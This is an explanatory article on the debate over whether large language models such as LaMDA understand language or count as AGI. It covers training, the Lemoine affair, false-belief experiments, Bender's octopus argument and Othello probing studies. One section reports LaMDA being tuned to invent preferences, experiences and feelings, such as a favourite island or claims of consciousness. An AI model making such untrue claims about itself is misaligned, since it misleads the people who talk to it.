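# Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his critics on whether language models understand and count as AGI

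## The people, the texts and the order of the exchange

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next piece of text. Companies usually then tune it with human feedback to hold a conversation or follow instructions. In December 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, published an essay arguing that LLMs understand what people say to them. In October 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than task-specific competence, had already arrived. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Melanie Mitchell disagreed with one or both claims, and the debate was still going on in 2026.

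Whether LLMs understand and whether they are generally intelligent are separate questions. Someone could grant that a model performs well on a very wide range of tasks and still deny that its words mean anything to it, or grant that it understands what happens when a bowling ball lands on a bottle and still find it too unreliable to count as generally intelligent. Consciousness is a third question, and in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask readers to keep it separate from intelligence. Agüera y Arcas had distinguished the three less sharply in an earlier paper he wrote alone, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), whose abstract moves from understanding to general intelligence and consciousness within three sentences.

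### The participants

Agüera y Arcas joined Google Research in 2013. His team built features for Pixel phones such as face unlocking and speech recognition, as he recounts in *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022). He also invented federated learning, a way to train a shared model across many devices without gathering users' data in one place. He has a stake in the debate because Google builds and sells LLMs, and he co-wrote the paper on LaMDA, the chatbot whose conversations supply most of the examples in his early essays. Norvig, formerly Director of Research at Google, had moved to Stanford by 2023. He and Stuart Russell wrote one of the most influential textbooks in AI.

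Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington who spent years building grammars in software for many languages. She says she has no interest in building AI and joined the argument because claims about AI kept intruding on her field and seemed to be leading to harm. She is connected to Google through her best-known paper on language models, from 2021, whose co-authors included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (a different person from Melanie Mitchell), who led Google's ethical AI team. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020, though the company said it had accepted her resignation, and dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later. In slides, Bender (2022) lists three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, and notes that the paper could not include co-authors with Google affiliations.

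All three of those men also co-wrote the LaMDA paper, so the camps were less separate than the later quarrel makes them look. In 2017 Agüera y Arcas wrote an essay with Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov against software that is claimed to read character from faces. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) criticises what he wrote about LLMs and shortly afterwards still points her audience to the 2017 essay.

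Hanna, a sociologist of technology who once worked at Google, directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving the company. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit machinery for manipulating symbols alongside neural networks, so an AGI made from neural networks alone would count against his research programme. Davis, his frequent co-author, is a professor of computer science at New York University. Melanie Mitchell holds a chair in complexity at the Santa Fe Institute and writes about how one could measure understanding in a machine. Bender and Hanna also have a stake in the debate, because they have written a book against AI hype.

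### How LaMDA learned to talk

To train an LLM, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times on other text.

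Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe pre-training LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages, over 90% of it in English. The largest version had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and took almost 58 days to pre-train on 1,024 of Google's own chips. Agüera y Arcas calls this stage unsupervised because nobody has to label the data. Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, object that the actual next word serves as a label, so the learning is supervised. Both descriptions fit the procedure, which many researchers call "self-supervised".

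A network that only continues text converses erratically, so Google tuned LaMDA further. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with it, each 14 to 30 turns long, and other crowdworkers rated the replies. A reply was "sensible" if it made sense in context and contradicted nothing said earlier, and "specific" if it suited that context in particular. The team wanted both because sensibleness alone is easy to achieve. A trivial program scores 70% on it by answering "I don't know" whenever it gets a question and "Ok" the rest of the time. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" doesn't count as specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" does. Raters also judged whether replies were interesting and, separately, whether they were safe. Google used these ratings to tune the model to score its own candidate replies, so that the system could drop the unsafe ones and show the user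 the best of the rest.

Agüera y Arcas gives a more everyday example. When asked for its favourite island, the model gets positive feedback for choosing Hawaii and negative feedback for "I don't know". He describes the tuning set as a few thousand sample turns of dialogue. Thoppilan and colleagues count about 121,000 turns for the quality ratings, so "a few thousand conversations" would be more accurate. That is still tiny compared with the pre-training text.

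LaMDA had never been to Hawaii, but raters looking for sensible and specific replies had no reason to mark it down for that. A separate check compared factual claims with outside sources, which contain no information about a chatbot's preferences. Agüera y Arcas calls the result "bullshitting" and says it is exactly what LaMDA was tuned to do. The same applies to anything LaMDA produced about its feelings.

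### From the octopus paper to *Daedalus*

Bender published on the question before Agüera y Arcas did. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, a fellow computational linguist, published a paper responding to what Bender describes as widespread claims that language models "understand" language. It includes a thought experiment about an octopus that learns only from the form of messages. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from her 2021 paper with Gebru and others, and refers to systems that string together linguistic forms by probability without reference to meaning. Much of that paper is about other topics, such as energy use, poorly documented training data and how fluent machine text can mislead people.

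Agüera y Arcas posted his essay on Medium in December 2021, with a note that the views were not necessarily his employer's. Melanie Mitchell answered on 18 December in a Twitter thread, which The Next Web reported. She called the essay thought-provoking but said that current models were far from understanding language. A revised version of the essay appeared in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

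Some of the changes between the Medium draft, *Do large language models understand us?*, and the *Daedalus* version matter to the dispute. In a passage on honesty, the draft says flatly that an LLM today has no experience of its own to tell the truth about. The corresponding passage in *Daedalus* lacks that sentence, and the new abstract also suggests that sequence learning and social interaction may suffice for consciousness. In the draft, Agüera y Arcas also asks readers to imagine an extremely well-read person who is deaf and blind, with no sense of touch, taste or smell and no memory of their own life. He grants that the comparison with LaMDA is "a stretch", then draws on Daniel Kish, a blind man who navigates by sonar, and on the writings of Helen Keller.

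Bender answered this part on her own blog. She argued that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that LLMs are like people with inner lives and relationships, and so ends up likening blind and Deafblind people to something that is not human. She later restated this moral objection to the analogy in an academic paper (Bender, 2024). Mitchell had already addressed a separate question in her thread, whether Keller's case supports Agüera y Arcas's claim about concepts.

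### The Lemoine affair

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test it for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient. He told the *Washington Post* that, had he not known he was talking to a program, he would have taken it for a young child with a knowledge of physics. He and a collaborator took their evidence to Google. According to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the company's head of responsible innovation, rejected it.

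Google put Lemoine on paid leave in early June 2022, and the *Post* ran the story that weekend. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'…* that the company's reasons included a leak of confidential information, and found AI researchers close to unanimous that Lemoine was wrong. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reported his firing in July.

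The timing was awkward for Agüera y Arcas, whose essay on neural networks' "strides towards consciousness" had come out in *The Economist* on 9 June, two days before the *Post* story. But he had seen the same sort of output as Lemoine and drawn a different conclusion. When he asked LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life, it replied that it had consciousness and feelings. He wrote that the exchange "does not prove anything". Lemoine's case, by contrast, seemed to rest on how plausible such replies were. *The Economist*'s *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* also pointed out that it was unclear whether Lemoine used "sentience" to mean the capacity for sensation or something looser, like a humanlike mind.

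Bender told the *Post*, in a remark reprinted by Mind Matters (2022), that machines could now "mindlessly generate words" but people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. She made the case at more length in *The Guardian* on 14 June. She and Agüera y Arcas agreed about Lemoine's own claim. Their difference came out in July, when the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *The Model Is The Message*, attributed Lemoine's inference to "motivated anthropomorphic projection" but added that systems like LaMDA might still be intelligent, or even conscious in some way, depending on how one defines the words. They thought that LaMDA, unlike a cloud in which someone sees a face, was modelling the person it talked to.

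### "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?"

That summer Agüera y Arcas published another long essay on Medium, "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", about value alignment, or whether and how people can give AI systems human values. He proposes telling a model in ordinary language what it should and should not do, an approach that relies on the earlier claim about understanding.

Bender and Hanna responded by reading it aloud on a livestream and commenting as they went, which began their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They had planned on one hour but needed three sessions, recorded on 31 August, 6 September and 23 September 2022. The first, later released as audio (*Can Machines Learn To Behave?*, Part 1, Bender and Hanna 2023), covered little more than the introduction. By the second (*Can Machines Learn To Behave?*, Part 2, Bender and Hanna 2022), they were replacing the phrase "an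 AI" with "a mathy-math" wherever it came up. They react live, often mockingly, and spend much of the time on the history of computing, but they also make arguments, one of which is central to the dispute.

Agüera y Arcas uses a Wikipedia article on Mount Melbourne, an Antarctic volcano, to explain what pre-training teaches. He describes the task as filling in blanked-out words, though LaMDA predicted the next token, a difference that matters little here. He says that filling in the mountain's name tests general knowledge, while filling in "volcano" tests comprehension of the passage. In a lecture on the essay, *Can Machines Learn How to Behave?*, he adds a case in which the missing words are distances in kilometres, with the miles given alongside, so that filling the gap takes a unit conversion. Bender replies, in the last of the three episodes by Bender and Hanna (2022), that the exercise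 is "always and only" a test of how word forms are distributed. Both are right about the procedure, but they disagree about what success at it means.

Bender also criticized the practical proposal. Agüera y Arcas had cited the work needed to address gender bias in Google Translate, for instance when a Turkish sentence does not specify whether a doctor is a man or a woman, and suggested that fixing such problems one at a time would take too much engineering. Bender answered that a company can choose not to build a general-purpose system if it has no time to fix the system's problems. She added that even if the instructions were in English, someone would still have to find out what the affected people need.

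Agüera y Arcas gave his lecture on 24 September, the day after that last recording, to a group interested in communication with other species. He told them that most researchers in the field probably still rejected his use of the word "understanding", but that he would keep using it.

### The AGI essay and after

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in *Noema* magazine that AGI was already here, repeating the 2022 essay's comparison of the new models with ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Marcus and Davis replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They had asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI, whether he accepted the argument. Legg also worked for Google, and Marcus and Davis took his diplomatic answer to mean that his colleagues had lowered the standard for AGI. They also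 quoted Melanie Mitchell, who disliked the *Noema* essay's condescension towards sceptics. Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to the essay on 23 October.

Nobody has recanted since. In 2025 Agüera y Arcas restated his position in a book, *What Is Intelligence?*, and in another *Noema* essay, "AI Is Evolving", written with James Manyika, a senior Google colleague. Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* in May of that year and the article "The Myth of AGI" a few weeks later. Bender includes both in *Media*, her list of public writing. In February 2026 she criticized the Medium draft of December 2021 in a Seattle lecture, and told her audience that she had found the same argument in *Nature* eight days earlier.

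## Agüera y Arcas's argument that statistics amount to understanding

In the abstract of his *Daedalus* essay, Agüera y Arcas writes that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He doesn't set the argument out step by step, but it rests on three premises:

1. A difference between "real" and "fake" understanding that no test could detect has no content, so people should stop talking about it.
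2. LLMs pass tests of understanding, of the kind teachers give their students.
3. Concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalisation, and a suitable neural network can learn such patterns from any input, text included.

The point about concepts addresses readers who think that a network trained only on text can't in principle understand, whatever its test scores. If all three premises hold, LLMs understand in a behavioural sense, meaning that understanding is whatever a performance test can detect. Bender and Koller instead use the word to mean linking language to something outside language. The claim that LLMs understand in "any falsifiable sense" goes further than the behavioural one, because researchers can also look inside a network and test claims about how it works.

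### Two conversations with LaMDA

Most of the essay's evidence comes from chats with LaMDA. In one, Agüera y Arcas types that he dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. LaMDA's reply is a question about whether it cut him. When he asks what broke, its answer is the bottle. He then types that he dropped a violin on the bowling ball and it broke, and this time LaMDA's answer is the violin.

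Grammar doesn't determine what "it" refers to in either sentence, so the right answer takes some knowledge of what breaks. The swap is a decent control because the bottle was underneath and the violin was on top, so a rule that picked the noun by its position would get one of them wrong. Agüera y Arcas adds in a note that no web page described these mishaps before his essay did, which rules out simple copying. But a model could still answer both correctly with a cruder rule, which is to pick whichever noun isn't the bowling ball, since bowling balls hardly ever break. One could call that rule a trick or a small piece of physics. To find out whether the model relies on it, someone would have to test the model with a glass bowling ball and a steel bottle.

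The other conversation tests theory of mind, the ability to model what another being knows, believes or wants. Alice puts her glasses in a coffee-table drawer and leaves the room. Bob sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. When asked where Alice will look first when she comes back, LaMDA answers the drawer, and adds that Bob has hidden the glasses under the cushion. Psychologists have given children versions of this "false-belief" test since the 1980s. A child who can't yet separate her own knowledge from Alice's will say the cushion.

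Agüera y Arcas treats theory of mind as central because he thinks conversation depends on it. To stay consistent with someone, a speaker has to keep track of what that person believes about the speaker. But the test is so well known that stories with this plot, and the published tests themselves, were probably in the training text. LaMDA could have said "drawer" because that is how such stories usually go.

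### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell and her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer took up this problem in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), a survey that uses a line from the Medium draft to represent the side that grants LLMs understanding. They describe how BERT, an earlier language model, performed on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose which of two statements fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT came close to human scores. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct option. When they rebuilt the test so that those words no longer gave the answer away, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of random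 guessing. Machine-learning researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning.

The BERT case is a problem for Agüera y Arcas's argument but doesn't refute it. He wrote that people should set aside the idea of "fake understanding" until they could tell it from the real thing. In this case they could, so the idea was useful. But they did it with a better test, which is what his premise requires.

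A harder case is a pair of systems that give the same answers on every test anyone thinks of, though one uses a compact model of causes and the other a vast store of correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for networks the size of LaMDA, any test may contain correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Taken strictly, this would mean that no score could count as evidence that a model understands, and Agüera y Arcas would be right to complain that the doubt is unfalsifiable. But Mitchell and Krakauer also ask for new methods that reveal the mechanisms behind the answers. Marcus raised a related worry in 2026 about defining AGI by behaviour alone. Mechanism matters in practice because it affects how a system handles cases unlike those it learned from. Agüera y Arcas can therefore dismiss the difference between the two systems only if it would not show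 up anywhere, including in answers to strange questions or inside the network.

Mitchell and Krakauer allow that LLMs may have their own kind of understanding. They describe human understanding as the search for compressed, causal accounts that need little data, as when astronomers moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. LLMs might instead understand through correlations on a scale no person could handle. Mitchell and Krakauer compare this with the "alien" intuition people see in AlphaZero's chess and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, and ask whether such correlations should still be called spurious. On this view, much of the dispute is over the word "humanlike". Agüera y Arcas never claimed that LaMDA learned as people do, and he says the amount of text it needed suggests that people learn far more efficiently.

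The field was split on the general question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed language-technology researchers on whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The survey drew 480 responses, and 51% of the people who took a side agreed. The figure rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the meaning they thought the field should use, so nobody knows how much of the split came from different definitions of the word. The statement was also about what some future model could do, and didn't mention LaMDA.

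A less famous result from the same survey is more relevant to Agüera y Arcas's argument. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. So some researchers must have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that no text-only test could measure that understanding. They would accept much of his conclusion but reject his reliance on typed conversations.

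### From anecdotes to experiments

In a footnote, Agüera y Arcas calls his dialogues "anecdotal" but "not in any way atypical", then warns that LaMDA's replies are sometimes off-target or nonsensical. He doesn't say how often, so although the two good conversations show that LaMDA could get such questions right, they are little evidence of how reliably it did so.

Critics also used anecdotes, among them Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* appeared in *The Economist* in June 2022, the same month as Agüera y Arcas's essay there. It describes absurd questions that he and a colleague put to GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. They asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it answered toast and fruit. They asked how many parts a violin will break into if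 someone drops a jelly bean on it, and it answered four. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. He doesn't mention Agüera y Arcas, but the violin question resembles the bowling ball story. LaMDA correctly picked the fragile object as the one that had broken, while GPT-3 gave a number of pieces for a violin that wouldn't break. The models were different, though, and both men chose their own examples.

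A year later, in a June 2023 interview excerpted in the post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned". GPT-4 still made too many mistakes for him to call it more intelligent than people, but he expected that to change very soon. He had long feared this. The comments on the post include a passage from Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book about a May 2014 meeting that Agüera y Arcas organised at Google, where Hofstadter told the engineers that he was terrified.

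Hofstadter remained skeptical of the text chatbots produce about themselves. In a later letter, which Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he writes that LLM passages about awakening machines read like recycled science fiction, with no sign of "genuine thinking". He could hold both views, since the letter is mostly about consciousness and the interview mostly about ability, but neither provides experimental evidence.

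Controlled tests of theory of mind soon followed, and the early results were mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to familiar stories so that the character would no longer be fooled, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she were.

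Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran a test similar to the Alice story. One character puts an object in a container, and another moves it to a different one, with or without the first character seeing. The team used 192 versions from an earlier study, which varied which container was mentioned first and which last. They measured which container each model assigned a higher probability as the next word after a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the". Of 41 models with openly available weights, 14 changed their predictions reliably depending on what the character had seen. The best model was 74.5% accurate and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people and 50% for guessing.

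This is a very direct test of "statistics" because it uses the model's word probabilities. Learning to predict text produced some sensitivity to what other people believe, but less than people have. However, the models were small. The best had 13 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as LaMDA, and accuracy rose by around eight points with each tenfold increase in size.

Larger, newer models do better, even at tasks that require more than describing a belief. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, turned the false-belief story into a team game. The player watches people come and go while objects move between containers. At the end, someone has to name what is in one of the containers, and a right answer earns that person's team a point. Before then, the player can do nothing, or can give up half a point to tell another character something or ask for information.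 Telling a teammate improves the team's score only if the teammate missed the last move.

Ackerman gave the game to 28 models and ten people. Models older than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, did no better than chance when they had to choose without first reasoning in writing. The most recent ones matched the human players at working out what others knew. But without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, for example after leaving the room while others stayed behind. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at everything. The human players came from chat channels on AI alignment, so their results mainly show that people can play the game.

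Adding irrelevant events to a story had little consistent effect on models that answered at once, but adding changes in what a character knew or believed made them less accurate. One would expect this if the models were tracking beliefs, and it is hard to explain if they were only matching the story to a familiar plot. The benefit from written reasoning also fits Agüera y Arcas's claim in the *Daedalus* essay that LLMs have to say the first thing that comes to mind, and that longer reasoning would take something like an inner dialogue.

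In August 2026, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* how models and people played two strategy games against computer opponents. One was rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, so that models couldn't rely on habits learned from the ordinary game. Some opponents anticipated the player's reasoning more deeply than others, and GPT-5 adjusted to them and outperformed the human players. In the other game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from those of 67 people, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model all earned significantly less. GPT-4.1 caught up when the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

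So the claim that LLMs pass the tests had little support in 2022 and has much better support now, at least for theory of mind and the best models. This doesn't show that LaMDA tracked Alice's beliefs in 2021. The older models Ackerman tested came out more than two years after LaMDA's chat about Alice's glasses, and they still failed the team game when they had to answer immediately.

### Helen Keller's colours

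Agüera y Arcas argues that a concept need not arrive through any particular sense. He quotes Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, on colour. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She thought of two kinds of red, one of warm blood and the other "of hell and hate". He comments that she could connect colour with her own senses only through language and metaphor. He then quotes LaMDA's output, which gives its favourite smells as spring rain and the desert after rain. He says LaMDA has no nose but does have a rich set of associations that, like Keller's sense of colour, comes from language and, through it, from other people's experience.

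Bender's charge that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people is a moral objection and doesn't affect the logic of Agüera y Arcas's argument. If she is right, he should have used another example. She counts as dehumanising any act that entails that a person is not fully human. Saying that Keller and LaMDA both acquired colour words without using eyes doesn't entail that. The Medium draft is more open to her charge, because it uses an imagined person without any senses to stand in for the machine.

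Bender also objects that he can't show LLMs to be like people, with inner lives, relationships and full personhood. To judge from Keller's own words, her body belongs on that list too. How much this matters depends on what Keller is supposed to be a counterexample to. Suppose someone claims that nobody can have a concept of red without seeing red. Keller refutes that if she had the concept and lacked the sight, and she need not resemble LaMDA in any other respect. (Even this is slightly untidy, since she could see until an illness at 19 months.)

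But LaMDA had no senses, so Keller's example supports the argument much less in its case. Her ideas of colour depend on warmth, touch and smell, such as the breeze, the blood, the faces she had kissed and the "rich, friendly brown of earth mold". She writes that the warm sun brings out odours that make her think of red. People can manage without any one sense, but it doesn't follow that anything could manage without all of them. Keller's body and her relationships are competing explanations of how she came to have her ideas of colour, so the likeness Bender asks about matters to the claim that something could understand without any senses.

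The imagined person in the Medium draft would have filled that gap. But nobody like that was available to ask, so the example can't show that such a person would have concepts. The *Daedalus* version proves less but is easier to defend. It drops the imagined person, Daniel Kish, the heading "Modality chauvinism" and Agüera y Arcas's statement that Keller's passage should give pause to anyone claiming LaMDA couldn't possibly understand "redness".

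The draft contains another argument that networks can have concepts. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can learn arbitrary functions, and a network five to eight layers deep can imitate a single brain cell. Agüera y Arcas infers that a brain can't compute anything that a computer can't. If he is right, some digital network could do what a brain does, but only evidence about actual models can show whether training on text produces one. Mitchell and Krakauer also dispute his definition of a concept. They hold that human concepts include knowledge of causes, which lets people explain things, intervene in the world and reason about what would have happened otherwise.

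The premise about concepts is the least secure of the three, but the argument depends on it least. Passing tests hard enough to rule out shortcuts is evidence that a model understands in the behavioural sense, even if nobody has a good theory of concepts.

### Zombies, attention and persons

Agüera y Arcas's argument that LaMDA understands doesn't require it to feel anything, although his essay opens by asking whether LaMDA is a philosophical zombie. He says that people can meaningfully test for understanding of a concept, but that it is unclear how anyone could test whether another being's feelings are real. Alan Turing described thinking from the inside as "a sort of buzzing", and Agüera y Arcas doubts that anyone can even ask rigorously whether LaMDA has one. Because his argument for understanding starts from tests, it can't settle whether LaMDA has feelings.

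Agüera y Arcas borrows a theory of consciousness from the Princeton psychologist Michael Graziano. According to Graziano, the brain automatically keeps a simplified model of what other people are attending to, which is why a good ventriloquist's puppet seems aware of its surroundings. He argues that consciousness arises when the brain applies the same process to itself. Agüera y Arcas finds this convincing and suggests that learning complex sequences may be the key to both theory of mind and consciousness.

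That would also make the Alice conversation a hint of consciousness. But this inference depends on Graziano's theory, which someone can reject without giving up any of the argument about understanding. In Ackerman's game, models that had to answer at once could track what others knew but not what they themselves had missed, so the ability to model others doesn't automatically bring the ability to model oneself. This is weak evidence against applying Graziano's theory to LLMs, because the game doesn't measure attention.

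Agüera y Arcas thinks there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who". He predicts that many people will settle the question of personhood by deciding that their relationships with machines matter more than whether the machines' feelings are real. He adds that his claims don't necessarily oblige anyone to give LLMs rights, or even the care people would give a dog.

His 2025 book, *What Is Intelligence?*, makes the claim about patterns part of a larger theory. He treats life as a form of computation, and intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. On this view, predicting the next word is an instance of what brains do, whereas critics had seen it as a poor imitation. The *Noema* essay with Manyika makes some of the same arguments more briefly and stresses that intelligence is collective. The theory gives him a fuller answer to people who say that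 machine learning is "just statistics". It doesn't help with BERT, because a model that relies on the word "not" is also predicting.

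## Bender's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Unlike Agüera y Arcas, who starts from what a model can do, Bender starts from what it was trained on. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), published in 2020, she and Koller argue that a system can't learn what language means from text alone, no matter how much text it gets or how good it is at learning.

The argument depends heavily on its definitions. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes in a file. *Communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window", for example, wants an actual window opened. *Meaning* is the relation between form and intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is the subset of E × I containing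 the pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. *Understanding* means recovering i from e.

Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be remarking on the room or asking for the window to be shut, so one expression can be paired with different intents. Bender and Koller therefore add a layer between the expression and the intent, the conventional meaning, which stays the same each time the expression is used. The listener combines this meaning with what she knows about the speaker and the situation to work out the intent. Agüera y Arcas similarly thinks that conversation depends on modelling the other person.

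The argument has three steps:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning links form to something outside it.
3. A system can't learn what is absent from its training data.

Bender concludes that a language model doesn't learn meaning, and she restated the argument briefly in 2024. Whether the training data contain only form is a question of fact, and the answer differs from model to model. Meaning, as she defines it, involves something outside form. Her claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone needs the most support.

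The idea is older than LLMs, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. Stevan Harnad compared a system that can explain its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes Bender and Koller's thought experiment as updating this problem, originally about rule-based programs, for systems that learn statistically.

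### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands. They find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and start to chat. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

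At first the octopus fools A, because much of the conversation is small talk and anything resembling B's earlier replies will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B how it went. The octopus has learned which words tend to appear near "coconut", but it has no idea what a coconut is and couldn't follow the instructions. It might still fool A with a vague compliment, since B used to give those. Finally a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and if A survives the attack, A discovers the deception.

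The story supports the claim that a system can't learn what its data leave out. Because the octopus is brilliant, its failure can't be due to poor learning ability. Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children don't seem to learn a language from television or radio alone and need to interact with people. This evidence is weaker support, since LLMs take in far more language than any child and learn from it differently.

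An LLM also has far more text to learn from than the octopus, which has overheard only two people. The LLM's training text includes survival manuals, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for sharpening a stick, written by many people who had handled sticks. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and its continuations would have been no help to A. Later chatbots that took only text as input could give usable advice, so the bear episode has proved a poor forecast of what such models would be unable to do. The blog essay *polly wants a better argument* uses the octopus test to argue that the parrot description fails even for models trained only to predict text.

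But Bender and Koller don't think the octopus understood even the messages it answered successfully. They say A, not the octopus, makes sense of the compliment about the catapult when A reads it.

### Parrots and their readers

The 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" turns this into a general description of language models as systems that produce text "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" refers to the role of probability in choosing the next word, and "parrot" to repeating something without understanding it. Bender says any coherence in the text is "in the eye of the beholder", because people make sense of language by imagining what somebody meant and can't help doing the same with machine text.

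On the podcast about the *Noema* essay, Bender and Hanna applied this argument to the essay's list of things LLMs can do. In Bender's view, answering questions, summarising, explaining and customer support are all the same task of continuing a string of text. A person words the request so that a continuation will look like an answer, then reads it as one. She said Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were failing to notice "their own sense-making capability".

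This explains the Lemoine affair well, and also why vague replies can seem wise. It works less well when the output has to be right about something specific. A charitable reader can find a point in a rambling paragraph, but can't make a faulty computer program run by reading it generously. When LaMDA's answer was that the violin broke, the reader had to interpret the word "violin" but didn't choose it.

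### Othello

The step from "absent" to "unlearnable" depends on what "absent" means. Something may be absent from a text because no sentence states it, or because nothing in the text gives any clue to it, and only the second kind of absence makes learning impossible. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats text as partial, indirect evidence about hidden states of the world, because different states can produce similar sentences.

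Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the idea on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the board or the rules. The network had 25 million parameters, and over 99% of its moves were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

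The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts what is on each square from the network's internal activity, and its predictions were mostly right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this result to discovering that an eavesdropper who has only heard the moves has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your game.

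A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also edited the network's activity to represent a different board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that the predicted next move changed to fit the new position. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) point out in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* that this worked even for positions no game can reach, where memorised games couldn't have supplied the answer.

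Later work has extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the editing experiment on networks trained on several variants of the rules at once. A probe trained on the classic game could edit the board in one of the variants about as well, so the networks seem to reuse much of the same internal board.

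The Othello network learned something that its data never stated, which refutes the broad reading of Bender and Koller's third step. But Othello is an unusually easy case because the moves completely determine the position, while English sentences leave most facts about the world unstated. Even in closed domains, prediction doesn't always produce a good internal model. Drożdż and Heilbron cite networks that predicted city routes almost perfectly using an incoherent internal map, and others that learned the paths of planets without recovering Newton's mechanics.

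### From board games to ordinary language

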